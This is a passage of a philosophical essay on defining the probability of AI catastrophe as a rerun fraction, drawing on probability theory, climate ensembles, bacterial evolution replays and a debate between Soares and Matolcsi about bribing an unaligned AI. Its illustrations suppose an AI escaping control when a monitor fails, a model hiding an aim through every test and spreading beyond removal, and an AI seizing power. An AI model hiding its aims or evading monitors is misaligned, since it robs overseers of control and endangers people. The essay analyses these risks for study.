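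For the real universe, Wallace thinks cosmology may remove the problem. Current theory suggests the universe began in one specific quantum state, the "local vacuum". There would then be no range of starting microstates to weigh, and all the probabilities would come from quantum mechanics. On a many-worlds reading, F for a coarse description would be the weight of the matching branches that end in catastrophe, divided by the weight of all branches that match the description in December 2026. Ben's fraction and Ana's would differ in how many branches they include, but both would use the Born rule. Wallace acknowledges that this rests on the theory of cosmic inflation, which serious scientists dispute. Some systems, such as the stars in our galaxy, also have probabilities that do not reduce straightforwardly to quantum uncertainty.

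### When the choice of measure hardly matters

Sometimes almost any sensible measure gives the same answer. Henri Poincaré's example, from 1896, was a wheel of fortune divided into equal, alternating red and black segments. If the wheel always starts from the same position, its initial speed alone determines which colour it stops on.

Suppose that the wheel has 40 segments, alternately red and black, and that friction slows it by 0.1 turns per second every second. A wheel that starts at v turns per second then makes v²/0.2 turns before it stops. Starting at 1.9 it makes 18.05 turns, and starting at 2.1 it makes 22.05. That difference of four turns covers 160 segments, so the range of starting speeds divides into 160 bands that alternately lead to red and black. Each band is about 0.00125 turns per second wide, much too narrow for a person to aim at.

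A person whose spins are spread evenly over this range gets red half the time. If another person favours faster spins, with frequency rising steadily until the fastest speed is twice as common as the slowest, red's share stays within about 0.1 percentage points of a half. Neighbouring bands are so close together that any smooth preference for faster or slower spins affects both colours almost equally. Mathematicians call this the method of arbitrary functions, because the function that describes how often each speed occurs can be nearly anything. If red instead covered a fifth of each pair of segments, its probability would be about 20%.

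Rosenthal turned this into a definition of objective probability, following ideas that Johannes von Kries published in 1886. Let S be the space of possible starting states and A the set of those that lead to the outcome. The outcome has probability p if, for every region I of S that is not too small,

μ(I ∩ A) / μ(I) ≈ p

The proportion of starting states that lead to the outcome must be about the same in every part of the space. Rosenthal calls this the natural-range conception of probability. Beisbart (2016), in *A Humean Guide to Spielraum Probabilities*, compares the pattern to a well-mixed dough, in which every spoonful has roughly the same composition.

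The condition needs the vague words "not too small" because a theorem of Henri Lebesgue's implies that around almost every point, the proportion tends to 0 or 1 as the region shrinks. On the wheel, this happens when a region fits inside a single band. The same happens to F as the description of the world approaches one exact microstate. The condition can also fail for another reason. Beisbart notes that a coin in the air satisfies it only during a certain period, because shortly before the coin lands, the regions that lead to heads and to tails have become large, and an observer could see which way it will fall.

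### Is AI catastrophe like the wheel?

Some possible catastrophes might satisfy Rosenthal's condition. Suppose a dangerous AI system escapes human control only if a power cut disables a monitoring system during a particular hour, and whether the power cut happens depends on a thunderstorm years from now. The starting states that lead to the power cut would be finely mixed with those that don't, like the bands on the wheel. Any smooth weighting of the possible states of the weather in December 2026 would therefore give the power cut nearly the same probability.

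Other catastrophes would depend on large, stable features of the present. Suppose that the head of a leading laboratory will one day have to decide whether to halt a dangerous training run. Nobody yet knows whether this person would be cautious or reckless under pressure, but the trait is lasting, and moving a few molecules in December 2026 won't change it. Let F be 5% among starting states in which the person is cautious and 50% among those in which the person is reckless. These are two large regions with different proportions, so the condition fails for M as a whole, and F depends on how much of M the measure assigns to each region. If the cautious states make up nine tenths of M, F is 9.5%. If they make up two thirds, it is 20%, and if they make up one third, it is 35%.

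The same person's health could depend on chaotic detail. If a chance illness in 2029 will decide who makes the choice, then starting states that lead to different decision-makers are finely mixed after all. So the test is whether small differences in the present decide who will be in charge, and that is hard to tell from knowing that leadership matters.

Another reason to expect the condition to fail is that people compensate for disturbances, as the builders did with the nudged plank, so a wide range of starting states can lead to the same outcome. Nothing makes such corrections to a wheel or a coin in motion. An AI system that pursued a goal competently would also compensate for disturbances. If such a system were going to seize power, a storm might change the day it succeeded without changing whether it did. Competent regulators could make an equally wide range of starting states end without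 catastrophe.

Anyone who thinks policy can reduce the risk has a further reason to doubt that AI catastrophe is like the wheel. Rosenthal observes that if the proportion differed between regions, people could systematically influence how often the outcome occurred. Conversely, if the proportion is the same in every region, a government cannot lower the risk through a crude intervention that moves the world from one large region of states to another, just as spinning the wheel harder does not make red more frequent.

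It may still be possible to divide M into smaller regions in which the condition holds, by fixing the laboratory head's character and every other large variable that matters. Each region would then have its own fraction, which would hardly depend on the measure. The measure would matter only for combining these fractions into a single F.

Rosenthal is cautious about social applications, because one case can count as an instance of several kinds of process with different starting-state spaces. He also holds that his probabilities belong to types of process and not to single occasions. This second point is less of an obstacle here than it might seem, because the rerun fraction is defined over an imagined type, all the worlds that fit M, even though history happens only once.

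### Can anyone justify a measure?

Even on the wheel, an unreasonable measure gives a different answer. Rosenthal considers a rescaled version of speed, which he calls angular* velocity, that stretches the black bands and shrinks the red ones. If each black band became three times as wide as the red one next to it, and we gave equal intervals of angular* velocity equal weight, red would have a probability of 25%. Angular* velocity determines the outcome just as well as ordinary speed does, so we need some reason to regard ordinary speed as the natural quantity before we can dismiss it.

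Even natural rescalings of a large variable can change the result, whereas only rather contrived ones do so for the wheel. Suppose that laboratory heads can be scored for caution from 0 to 10, and that catastrophe follows if the score is below 2. Giving equal weight to equal intervals of the score makes F 20%. Someone else might use the square of that score, which runs from 0 to 100. The threshold is then 4, and giving equal weight to equal intervals of the new scale makes F 4%. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Volume in the space of particle positions and momenta would in principle determine the right scale, because a person's caution depends on the state of their brain, but nobody can convert a volume of brain states into a scale of caution.

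Appeals to neutrality don't help either. Ismael gives the example of a guest who wonders what the hosts will serve for dinner. The guest could give equal credence to every recipe in the cookbook, or give half to sea bass on quinoa pilaf and half to everything else. The second choice amounts to a strong suspicion that the hosts will serve sea bass. Giving equal weight to catastrophe and to everything else is likewise a very specific opinion.

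Of the several ways philosophers have proposed to justify a measure, Rosenthal prefers one from the philosopher Jill North. It holds that the standard physical quantities give the simplest overall formulation of physics, so the measures built on them are objectively special. Another difficulty is that a wheel's actual spins might cluster on the red bands for some systematic reason. Von Kries thought that any such pattern must have a cause, such as a magnet in the wheel, and that a fuller description of the starting state should include it. Rosenthal finds this plausible but worries that it can protect the theory from any refutation. In 2009 he argued in *The Natural-Range Conception of Probability* that he could answer the charge of circularity, that his definition presupposes the probabilities it is meant to explain, but by 2012 he described how to complete the account as an open question.

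Others use actual frequencies or rational belief. Beisbart, following Michael Strevens and Marshall Abrams, adds a requirement that restricts some actual frequencies, and argues that the resulting account is neither circular nor dependent on an arbitrary measure. This may work for coins, which people toss often, but it is much less useful for the starting conditions of an AI catastrophe, because December 2026 happens only once. Wayne Myrvold instead treats the permitted measures as the credences a person could reasonably have about the starting state. This is close to how people estimate AI risk in practice, but it makes F depend partly on what a reasonable person believes and not only on the world.

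The problem therefore remains unsolved for the large variables on which AI catastrophe seems most likely to depend. Anyone who estimates what fraction of reruns from a coarse restart end in catastrophe should at least be able to say how they weighted those variables.

### Climate models as a precedent

Climate scientists already rerun computer models of the world many times from slightly different starting points. David Stainforth and colleagues, in *Confidence, Uncertainty and Decision-Support Relevance in Climate Predictions* (2007), distinguished microscopic from macroscopic uncertainty about the starting state. Microscopic uncertainty concerns small features that mix quickly, such as the details of today's winds. It makes individual runs differ but has no significant effect on the range of climates across a large set of runs. Macroscopic uncertainty concerns large, slowly changing features,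 such as ocean circulation, and can shift the whole range.

The Large Ensemble of the Community Earth System Model isolates the microscopic kind almost completely. Jennifer Kay and colleagues, who described it in 2015, ran one model 30 times from 1920 to 2100 with the same historical influences on the climate and the same high-emissions scenario. Nearly all the runs began with air temperatures that differed by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree, the size of a computer rounding error. These differences were enough to produce decades in which global warming paused in some runs and continued in others. This variability alone could spread the projections about as widely as the differences between many research centres' climate models. All the runs still became much warmer by 2100.

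In *Irreducible Uncertainty in Near-Term Climate Projections* (2016), Ed Hawkins and colleagues compared the two kinds of uncertainty directly, using a simpler global model called FAMOUS. Carbon dioxide in the model rose by 1% a year, doubling in about 70 years. In some sets of runs, every run had the same starting ocean state and only the starting atmosphere differed. Another set started from a range of ocean states, and its temperatures were more widely spread however far ahead the researchers looked.

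For some ocean states, differences in the atmosphere alone could give any place in Europe either strong cooling or rapid warming over 20 years. But how likely each was depended heavily on the ocean state the runs shared, especially the strength of the Atlantic circulation that carries heat northwards. Over longer periods, the sets of runs agreed better as warming from carbon dioxide came to dominate.

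These ensembles show when the choice of measure matters. How a modeller distributes the rounding errors makes little difference, because chaos mixes them within weeks and almost any smooth distribution leads to the same range of climates. But the choice of ocean states, and how often each is included, makes a large difference for decades. For AI, the weather in December 2026 is like the rounding errors, while the character of a laboratory's leadership, the strength of its security and the aims of its models may be more like the ocean. Imagining reruns that differ only in microscopic details could easily give too narrow a spread of outcomes for Ben's description, as using a single ocean state would have done for the researchers.

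### Three descriptions of December 2026

The table gives three possible descriptions of the world on the start date, each containing everything in the one above it. A model's weights, in the last column, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input.

| Description | What it fixes | What it leaves free | Weights of current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | The main AI companies and their best-known models; the broad state of regulation and international relations; the absence of a catastrophe so far | Most staff, most security arrangements, unpublished research, private plans | Free, as long as the models behave roughly as reported |
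| Dossier | Every senior official and executive; each company's chips, budget and safety rules; every model's score on every test so far | Private intentions, undiscovered security flaws, people's health | Free, as long as the test scores come out the same |
| Archive | The contents of every computer, including code, messages and models; everyone's medical records; the state of the oceans and large weather systems | Individual molecules, gusts of wind, most details of people's brains | Fixed exactly |

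Even an archive of every model's weights is a coarse description in the physical sense. A computer stores each digit of a weight in a component that contains many atoms, and it reads the same digit however those atoms are vibrating. Fixing every weight of every model therefore still leaves infinitely many possible microstates.

Fixing the weights could change F considerably. Suppose a widely used model may have a hidden aim that no test has revealed, and that it has this aim in a tenth of the starting states that fit the dossier. If catastrophe follows in 90% of the reruns where the model has the aim and in 10% of the others, F for the dossier is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The archive fixes the weights, so the model has the aim either in every rerun or in none. If nothing else that the archive adds makes a difference, F for the archive is either 90% or 10%.

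The same relation holds for any description that we divide into finer ones. If finer description i takes up a share wᵢ of the coarse region and has its own fraction Fᵢ, then

F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

as long as the measure stays the same. Extra detail can raise F or lower it, but the fractions for all the possible details must average out to the original one. A person who hears that a more detailed restart gives a higher figure should not conclude that either figure is mistaken.

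The choice of measure matters a great deal under the dossier, which allows any set of model weights that would produce the recorded scores. One could count all those sets equally, and measuring by plain volume in the present comes close to this, because each set takes up about the same amount of physical space in a computer's memory. But many are sets that no training method would ever find, and they might behave bizarrely outside the tests. The Mentaculus would count each set by the total probability of the past histories that lead to a company training that model. This seems much closer to what people mean when they ask what a model that passed its tests is really like. Using this measure requires estimating how often the training methods in use produce hidden aims, which researchers can partly study by experiment.

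The archive fixes an AI model completely, because its weights are all that distinguish it from other models, but it fixes a company's chief executive only as far as messages and medical records go. Reruns from the archive would all begin with identical AI systems, yet the same executive might be willing to halt a dangerous project in some of them and unwilling in others. Removing that variation would require recording the relevant structure of the executive's brain, which nobody knows how to record or read.

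## Choosing the start date

Ana and Ben both start their reruns in December 2026. Starting in 1990, or an hour before a disaster, could give a very different fraction of reruns that end in catastrophe, even if everything else in either specification stayed the same.

David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) describes a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, fall to 26% by 11:30 because the walker has strayed into a bad area, and rise to 78% by 11:45 after some luck. The walker arrives at 11:49, and the chance is 100% from then on. These figures don't conflict, because each is the chance at a different time. Lewis adds that people who leave out the time usually mean the beginning of the period in question, so even afterwards someone could say that the chance was 42%.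 AI catastrophe has no such obvious beginning, so a person who quotes 20% may mean from today or from whenever they last thought carefully about it.

Lewis also held that the past is no longer chancy. As *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* explains his view, an event before a given time can only have a chance of 0 or 1 at that time. This fits Ana's reruns, which all continue the same history, but not Ben's. Suppose a spy may have copied a company's best model in November 2026 without anyone noticing. The theft happened in only some of the histories that fit a newspaper reader's description, so Ben's ensemble gives it a fraction between 0 and 1 even though it is in the past. For a coarse restart, the start date settles only the past events that the description records.

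### How the fraction moves as the start gets later

We can move the start to a later date by keeping the reruns that match what has happened in the meantime and discarding the others. On the usual reading of Lewis, chances change over time in the same way. According to *Lewis on chance*, his formulation implies that later chances come from conditioning earlier ones on the history in between.

The earlier fraction must then be the average of the possible later fractions. Suppose the walker has a 42% chance of success at 11:00 and could be in many places by 11:30. If half of those places by weight offer a 26% chance, the other half must average 58%, because (26 + 58)/2 = 42. The same averaging rule links a coarse description to the finer ones within it, except that here the passage of time supplies the extra detail.

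Nobody can consistently hold that F is 10% now and also expect it to average 15% for a start date next year. But they can still think that a move in one direction is more likely. For example, F might have a 95% chance of falling from 10% to 8% and a 5% chance of rising to 48%, which keeps the average at 10% (0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 48 = 10). Reruns from next year would then probably end in catastrophe slightly less often than reruns from this year, but that would not show that the original 10% was too high.

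The rule also limits how often F can make a large move. Suppose F is 0.1 today, and let q be the weight of the histories in which F reaches 0.9 from some later start. Follow each of those histories until F first gets that high, and follow all the others to the deadline. Today's F is the average of the values at these stopping points. Histories that reach 0.9 contribute at least 0.9q to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero, so

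0.1 ≥ 0.9q, which means that q ≤ 1/9

By the same reasoning, the chance that F ever rises from a to b is at most a/b. Mathematicians call a quantity that obeys the averaging rule a martingale, and this bound is a version of Ville's inequality.

In this example the true chance, q, must be close to the bound. F is 1 once a catastrophe has happened, so F reaches 0.9 in every history that ends in catastrophe. Those histories make up a tenth of the total, so q is between 10% and 11.1%. False alarms, in which F reaches 0.9 but no catastrophe follows, can make up at most about 1.1% of all histories.

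The total movement of F is limited in a similar way. F will be exactly 0 or 1 by the deadline, so if it is 0.1 today, its final value has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so the squares of all the changes add up to 0.09 on average. If F moved by 0.1 every year, the outcome would be settled after nine years on average. The same arithmetic applies to the credences of someone who updates consistently, so a forecaster whose p(doom) has swung up and down by ten points every few months for years is probably overreacting to the news.

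As the start date moves later, F therefore drifts towards 0 or 1. We can tell from today's F how often each will happen, but not which one will. If F is 10% today, it must eventually fall in the nine-tenths of histories that avoid catastrophe. People sometimes predict that the risk will rise as advanced AI gets closer, and this will turn out to be true in the other tenth.

Published estimates do not always have to obey the averaging rule. Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade, but the same words spoken in 2028 would refer to a different decade and so to a different outcome. With coarse descriptions, the rule can also fail if the later description leaves out facts the earlier one contained, or if the speaker changes the measure along with the date.

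### Seventy-five coin flips

In a 2024 debate about bargaining with a hostile AI, several AI safety researchers argued about how much the start date matters. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed that if humans succeed in aligning advanced AI, they should simulate many worlds like ours and reward any simulated AI that seizes power but leaves people alone. An AI that took over the real Earth might then spare it, because it could not rule out being in one of those simulations, where giving up one planet would earn it ten.

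Only survivors can provide such rewards, so the plan depends on their share of the branch weight. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI takeover, had already suggested that this share might be tiny. He pointed out that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival is different from thinking that humanity survives in 20% of the Everett branches that start from the present. His own guess was that the result is "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other. If survival required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to go the right way, the survivors' share would be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Common estimates of the number of stars in the observable universe span a range that includes 4 × 10²². Even by offering everything they had, survivors could therefore hardly secure one star for the losers, if the AI valued matter in proportion to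 its quantity.

Matolcsi did not believe the share was so small. He also asked why the calculation should start from the present rather than from 200 years ago. Any civilisation roughly like ours could run the simulations, including one that diverged from our history in the 1820s and later handled AI better.

Soares replied that choosing the branch point involves a trade-off. People who split from us just before the end would care about us most, since they are almost the same people, but nearly all of them die too. A history that split off long ago is more likely to survive, but its people would have an enormous number of other doomed populations to rescue. He asked readers to imagine being unsure whether civilisation can bumble its way to aligned AI or is far from capable of it. He then asked how far back they would have to go, in the second case, for 75 coin flips to be able to produce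 a capable civilisation.

At first Matolcsi thought Soares was talking about the literal last minute before someone switches on the AI. He remained surprised after learning that the period could be several years. In five years, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development, or a president in Central America might legalise experiments on designer babies that turn out to work. He thought failure could not be so overwhelmingly likely when there were many such routes to success. Soares answered that a ratio of around 2⁷⁵ between the two outcomes wouldn't be that shocking, because it would mean only that humanity had not been "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from the other outcome.

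#### The argument from one person's birth

Matolcsi then asked why Soares worked on AI safety at all. Quantum fluctuations had determined that Soares was born instead of a less gifted sibling, so if all the fluctuations of the past 50 years could change the chance of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's career could not change it by more than that either, and he would do more good by buying malaria bednets. Soares replied that he had meant years, not decades. He was fairly confident that quantum fluctuations change who is born, so reruns starting 50 years ago could "reroll the population dice".

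Matolcsi thought that the same argument works over a single year. People who matter to AI safety fall ill, die or lose their careers in scandals, and he put each person's chance of this at 0.1% a year or more. After a year, a lucky branch at the 90th percentile should therefore contain about a hundredth of a year more of Soares's work, or the equivalent, than the median branch. But if survival has a total share of 2⁻⁷⁵, then by the averaging rule the luckiest tenth of branches cannot average more than ten times that, or about 2⁻⁷². From these numbers, Matolcsi calculated that a full year of Soares's work could reduce the risk by at most 2⁻⁶². He granted that even this might be worth doing with the whole future at stake, but at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ he would recommend fighting malaria instead.

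Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the argument more explicit. He assumed that Soares was 35, and that the chance of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion if Soares had never been born. Thirty-five years ago, about one random bit could have decided whether somebody equally useful was born. A single bit can therefore shift the risk by around one in ten billion, so 75 bits should be able to shift it by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

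For a start date only ten years back, Greenblatt imagined using ten bits to change the weather so that Soares avoided an illness that would have kept him from working for a week. If Soares's career lasts 20 years, a week is about a thousandth of it and is worth about one part in ten trillion. The chance that all ten bits come out right is about one in a thousand, which brings the total to roughly 10⁻¹⁶, still millions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

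These are good arguments against anyone who thinks that survival's share of branches averages 2⁻⁷⁵ over everything they consider possible, but they are much weaker against a claim about what follows if the Earth is doomed. Greenblatt called his own argument a bit messy for a similar reason. Soares's work could be very helpful or almost useless depending on facts about the problem, and the figure of one in ten billion is an average over both cases. If alignment is far beyond our civilisation, an extra week of one person's work might not change the outcome in any appreciable share of branches, however valuable it would be if the problem were easier. Ben Pace, another participant, suspected that people in the thread had confused the ratio between different quantum worlds with their uncertainty about that ratio.

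#### What Soares meant

Soares then clarified that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the point at which survivors could no longer trade for a star, and that he had never meant it as an estimate of anyone's chances. The only people whose chances of survival he had put below that were those at the very end, who can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories coming towards them. He had begun with this extreme case as an obvious starting point, before asking how the odds improve from earlier branch points.

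| Start of the reruns | Soares's view, supposing that the Earth is doomed |
|---|---|
| Fifty years before 2024 | Very likely that 75 or fewer quantum coin flips could have led to a good outcome |
| 2024 | Unsure, and different in different doomed worlds; his best guess is that it would take more than 75 |
| The last moments, with the factories approaching | Survival far less likely than 2⁻⁷⁵ |

He agreed that survival from 2024 is much more likely than 2⁻⁷⁵ in some of the worlds he considered plausible, and said those were the worlds that gave him a reason to act. While negotiating a bet with Matolcsi later, he also conceded two points about the simulations, but neither concerned the start date.

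By the end, the two men disagreed much less about start dates than it had seemed. Both accepted that quantum events decades ago could have had a large influence, and that someone who can already hear the factories is almost certain to die. They still disagreed about the last few years before a catastrophe, for which neither had much evidence.

Most of these differences barely change the rerun fraction, F. If survivors have a share of one in ten billion, F is 99.99999999%, and if they have a share of 2⁻⁷⁵, F is higher still. Anyone who uses F to describe the danger would call catastrophe certain in both cases. The difference matters a great deal, though, to somebody who hopes that survivors will pay a ransom, and Greenblatt remarked that even one in ten billion would be rough from that point of view.

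### Points of no return

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares guessed that the odds of survival get much worse at certain points of no return. He did not know whether these lie weeks, months or years before the end, but he ruled out decades, again because decades allow a different set of people to be born. His guess depends on how quickly small differences grow into large ones, and it assumes that different people would have a real chance of handling the problem better. If alignment is so hard that no likely generation of humans could solve it in time, the point of no return may lie much further back.

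The date of the point of no return also depends on how strictly we read "almost every rerun". If 99% is enough, one rerun in a hundred from that point still avoids catastrophe. Under Soares's threshold, where only one in 4 × 10²² avoids it, the date comes later in the same history, possibly by years.

A point of no return can pass without anyone noticing. Suppose a company trains a model with a hidden aim, no test reveals the aim, and the model spreads to so many computers that nobody could remove it. F from an exact restart could jump from 30% to 99% within a month. F for a newspaper reader's description might not change, because the newspapers would be the same if the model were harmless. Points of no return can also lead to safety, for example if researchers find a reliable method of alignment and every laboratory adopts it.

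### Why an earlier start need not give a middling answer

If F from a late start is close to 0 or 1, choosing an earlier start won't necessarily move it toward the middle. More was undecided in 1900 than is now, but F from 1900 is an average over every world that might have existed by 2026, most of them very unlike ours, and that average can also be close to 0 or 1.

A calendar deadline pushes it towards 0. If the outcome is extinction through AI before 2050, a rerun from 1900 has only 150 years in which to develop advanced AI and then suffer the catastrophe. A longer economic depression or a nuclear war in the 1960s might delay the technology until 2080. The rerun would then count as free of catastrophe, even if everyone died in 2081. For catastrophes that require advanced AI,

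F(1900) = (share of reruns that develop advanced AI before 2050) × (share of those in which catastrophe follows before 2050)

The share that develops it in time is probably much larger for reruns from December 2026, which begin with a huge AI industry. F can therefore be far higher from 2026 than from 1900, even if AI is no more dangerous in our history than in the average alternative. This is consistent with the averaging rule because the other possible versions of 2026 include many with no AI industry, where F is close to 0.

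Most of this effect disappears without a deadline. Someone could instead set a relative deadline, such as 30 years after the first AI system that can do most scientific research, and count only the reruns that produce such a system. The reruns would then measure how dangerous these systems tend to be, but not how likely anyone was to build them by a given date.

How many reruns from 1900 reach advanced AI by 2050 depends on which parts of history are fragile. Who gets born is among the most fragile, and changes in who is born spread. A different child leads a different life, which changes when their friends, colleagues and partners have children, and within a few generations almost nobody from our history would exist. In nearly every rerun from 1900, different people would run the AI companies, if there were any.

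Technology seems much less fragile. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and in 1958 and 1959 Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each invented an integrated circuit. Such cases suggest that if one inventor had never been born, another would often have made the same discovery a few years later. Novels are more fragile, since nobody else would have written *Middlemarch* if George Eliot had not. Political movements and religions may lie in between, since some of their ideas were almost bound to occur to somebody and others owe a lot to one founder. Less detailed descriptions of history also hold in more reruns. A one-sentence history of the world, in which people took up farming and later built factories, might hold in nearly all of them even if every war and empire were different.

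If that is roughly right, most reruns from 1900 would eventually produce advanced AI, provided civilisation survived. But small delays can add up, and a discovery that is almost inevitable by 2100 may be quite unlikely by 2050. Who builds the first dangerous systems, and how cautious they are, could depend on chance as much as the history of any one company does. An early start date would vary all of this but leave the difficulty of alignment unchanged. If alignment is hopelessly hard, reruns from 1900 would differ mainly in when people run into the problem.

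### Bacteria restarted from different dates

Biologists can restart a population of bacteria from an earlier point, which nobody can do with human history. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from the same strain of *E. coli*. Researchers have fed them every day since then, with some interruptions, in a liquid that contains a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. They also regularly freeze samples, which they can revive years later. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive* … (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that cells in one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years. After 30 years, it was still the only one of the twelve to have done so.

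One success in twelve suggests that about 8% of reruns would succeed if they started from the original strain and lasted 30 years, but with so few populations, the result is statistically compatible with anything from under 1% to nearly 40%. The success might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or earlier mutations in that population might have made it more likely.

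Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by replaying evolution from different dates. They revived bacteria frozen at many points in that population's history and gave them new chances to evolve the ability. If only one rare mutation mattered, the start date should have made no difference. But the ability evolved again 17 times across three sets of replays, always in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells taken from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that some change by generation 20,000 had made the later step more likely.

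In that population, the equivalent of F rose long before the ability appeared at about 31,500 generations. But it stayed low, and the great majority of replays failed to produce the ability even from late starts. Moving the start date can therefore change F by a large factor without bringing it near a point of no return.

*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that people use "contingent" in two senses. A contingent event may simply be unlikely, or it may depend on an earlier event and become quite likely once that has happened. The replays support some dependence of the second kind, though "quite likely" would be too strong for citrate use. If an AI catastrophe depended on an earlier event in this way, F would jump when that event occurred, perhaps years before any harm.

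Not everyone accepts that the citrate result shows how much evolution depends on history. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, return to the dispute, citing their group's earlier experiments, which produced citrate users much faster by selecting for them directly. Early and late starts still differ under Lenski's conditions, but those experiments show that the fraction of reruns that produce citrate users also depends on conditions after the start. The rarity of citrate use in Lenski's flasks is therefore partly due to what researchers fed the bacteria.

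### When was the Cuban missile crisis settled?

With human history, we have to rely on people's judgment about when an outcome became settled, and evidence suggests that this judgment is unreliable. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked professional observers of world politics about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Looking back over the two weeks of the crisis, the experts judged how likely a peaceful end had been on each date, and also how likely a more violent end had been. In effect, they estimated a rerun fraction for each start date.

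The experts' estimates for peace rose gradually and those for violence fell gradually, so as a group they did not see one decisive day. Every ending is either peaceful or violent, so the two probabilities should add up to 100% on any date. When experts judged all the violent endings together, the totals were only slightly too high. But when they separately judged six narrower kinds of violent ending, distinguishing, for example, conventional from nuclear fighting, the totals were well over 100%. Judging the narrower kinds also made war seem possible until later in the crisis.

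The excess shows that at least some of the answers were wrong, but not which ones. Experts who thought of violence as one category may have overlooked real possibilities, and those who went through the possibilities one by one may have given each one too much weight. Tetlock and Lebow found evidence of bias in both directions. Experts who were committed to a general theory of politics and liked firm explanations tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone differently. Experts who put more effort into imagining alternatives risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

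Lebow later argued in *Facing Nuclear War* (2023) that rigorous counterfactual analysis shows the risk of unintended escalation in the nuclear age was higher than people generally assume. That may well be true, since people who know the outcome was peaceful easily forget how things looked at the time. But listing ways a crisis could have gone wrong is what inflated the experts' totals, so the argument needs probabilities that still add up to 100% once the peaceful endings are included.

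People who ask whether the world has already passed a point of no return with AI can make the same error. Someone might give humanity a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe if history were rerun from December 2026. If asked separately about escape through a treaty, a technical breakthrough, a frightening accident that leads to regulation, and a long slowdown in AI progress, their answers might add up to 60%, even after allowing for overlap. Splitting catastrophe into several detailed scenarios could inflate its probability just as much. A forecaster can catch this by dividing 100% among all the outcomes, good and bad, separately for each start date.

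## Facts that are the same in every rerun

An earlier start date or a coarser description lets more things differ between reruns, but the laws of physics and the truths of mathematics stay the same. Some of the facts that matter most for AI catastrophe probably follow from those laws and truths, and we call these facts "unknown constants" because nobody knows them yet.

The difficulty of alignment is probably the same in every rerun. Suppose a reliable method exists and takes 50,000 researcher-years to find on average. Reruns differ in how many people work on the problem and how lucky they are, but that average doesn't change.

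The rate at which a training method produces a given kind of model is also constant. With the same data and settings but different random numbers, a method might give a model a hidden aim in 3% of training runs, or in 60%. If the description of the present doesn't fix the weights of current models, a particular model can have the aim in some reruns and not in others, but the rate stays the same because it is a fact about the method.

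Physics and chemistry also limit what an AI system could do, however intelligent it was. For example, a plan to seize power might need factories that copy themselves within days, and if such factories are physically impossible, they won't exist in any rerun.

Other facts are constant in one ensemble and variable in another. The character of the laboratory head in the earlier example varies across Ben's ensemble, but Ana's reruns all start with the same person in the same state. If nothing else in the exact state mattered, her F would be 5% with a cautious head and 50% with a reckless one. She could still be 20% confident of catastrophe if she thought the head was twice as likely to be cautious as reckless.

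The difficulty of alignment is the same in every rerun because a rerun obeys the actual laws. If we let it vary, as Ben does with the laboratory head, most of the reruns would be histories that could never happen. We could weight them only by the speaker's own opinions about how hard alignment is, so F would just be the speaker's credence.

### Credence as an average of fractions

If F would be F₁ for one possible value of the constant, F₂ for another and so on, a person's credence in catastrophe should be

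C = c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + … + cₙFₙ

where cᵢ is their credence that the constant has value i. This resembles the formula for dividing a coarse description into finer ones, but the weights there came from the measure, while these come from a person's evidence. Two people can therefore agree about every Fᵢ and still have different credences in catastrophe.

Suppose that F, the fraction of reruns that end in catastrophe, is 0.01 if alignment is easy and 0.99 if it is hard, and that someone thinks the two are equally likely. Their credence in catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.50. But they would be wrong to say that catastrophe happens in half of all reruns, because they are certain that F is either 0.01 or 0.99.

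How far a constant pushes F towards 0 or 1 depends on how uncertain people are about it, compared with how much reruns vary. Suppose catastrophe happens whenever the difficulty of alignment exceeds the effort people have made by the time dangerous systems arrive, and effort is normally distributed across reruns with a standard deviation of one unit. A forecaster's beliefs about the difficulty also follow a normal distribution, centred on the average effort. If the standard deviation of those beliefs is one unit, all values of F between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. If it is ten units, there is an 82% chance that F is below 1% or above 99%. The forecaster's credence in catastrophe is 50% in both cases.

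For reruns from December 2026, the wider uncertainty seems closer to the truth. Informed people disagree about whether alignment needs a few more years of ordinary engineering or is far beyond anything our civilisation could manage, and luck over the next few years is unlikely to change total research effort by as large a factor. Effort would vary much more across reruns from 1900, so the fixed difficulty of alignment would determine their outcomes less.

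An F close to 0 or 1 does not make people's efforts pointless. If nearly all reruns from today end safely, that may be because people did the necessary work in nearly all of them. When Matolcsi asked why Nate Soares worked on AI safety if the outcome was so overdetermined, Soares asked in return whether someone in a fully deterministic universe should give up just because its fate was already fixed. He said he was still unsure about things such as how sensitive the public is to argument and how sensibly governments would respond if opinion shifted.

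### A faulty program gives the same wrong answer in every branch

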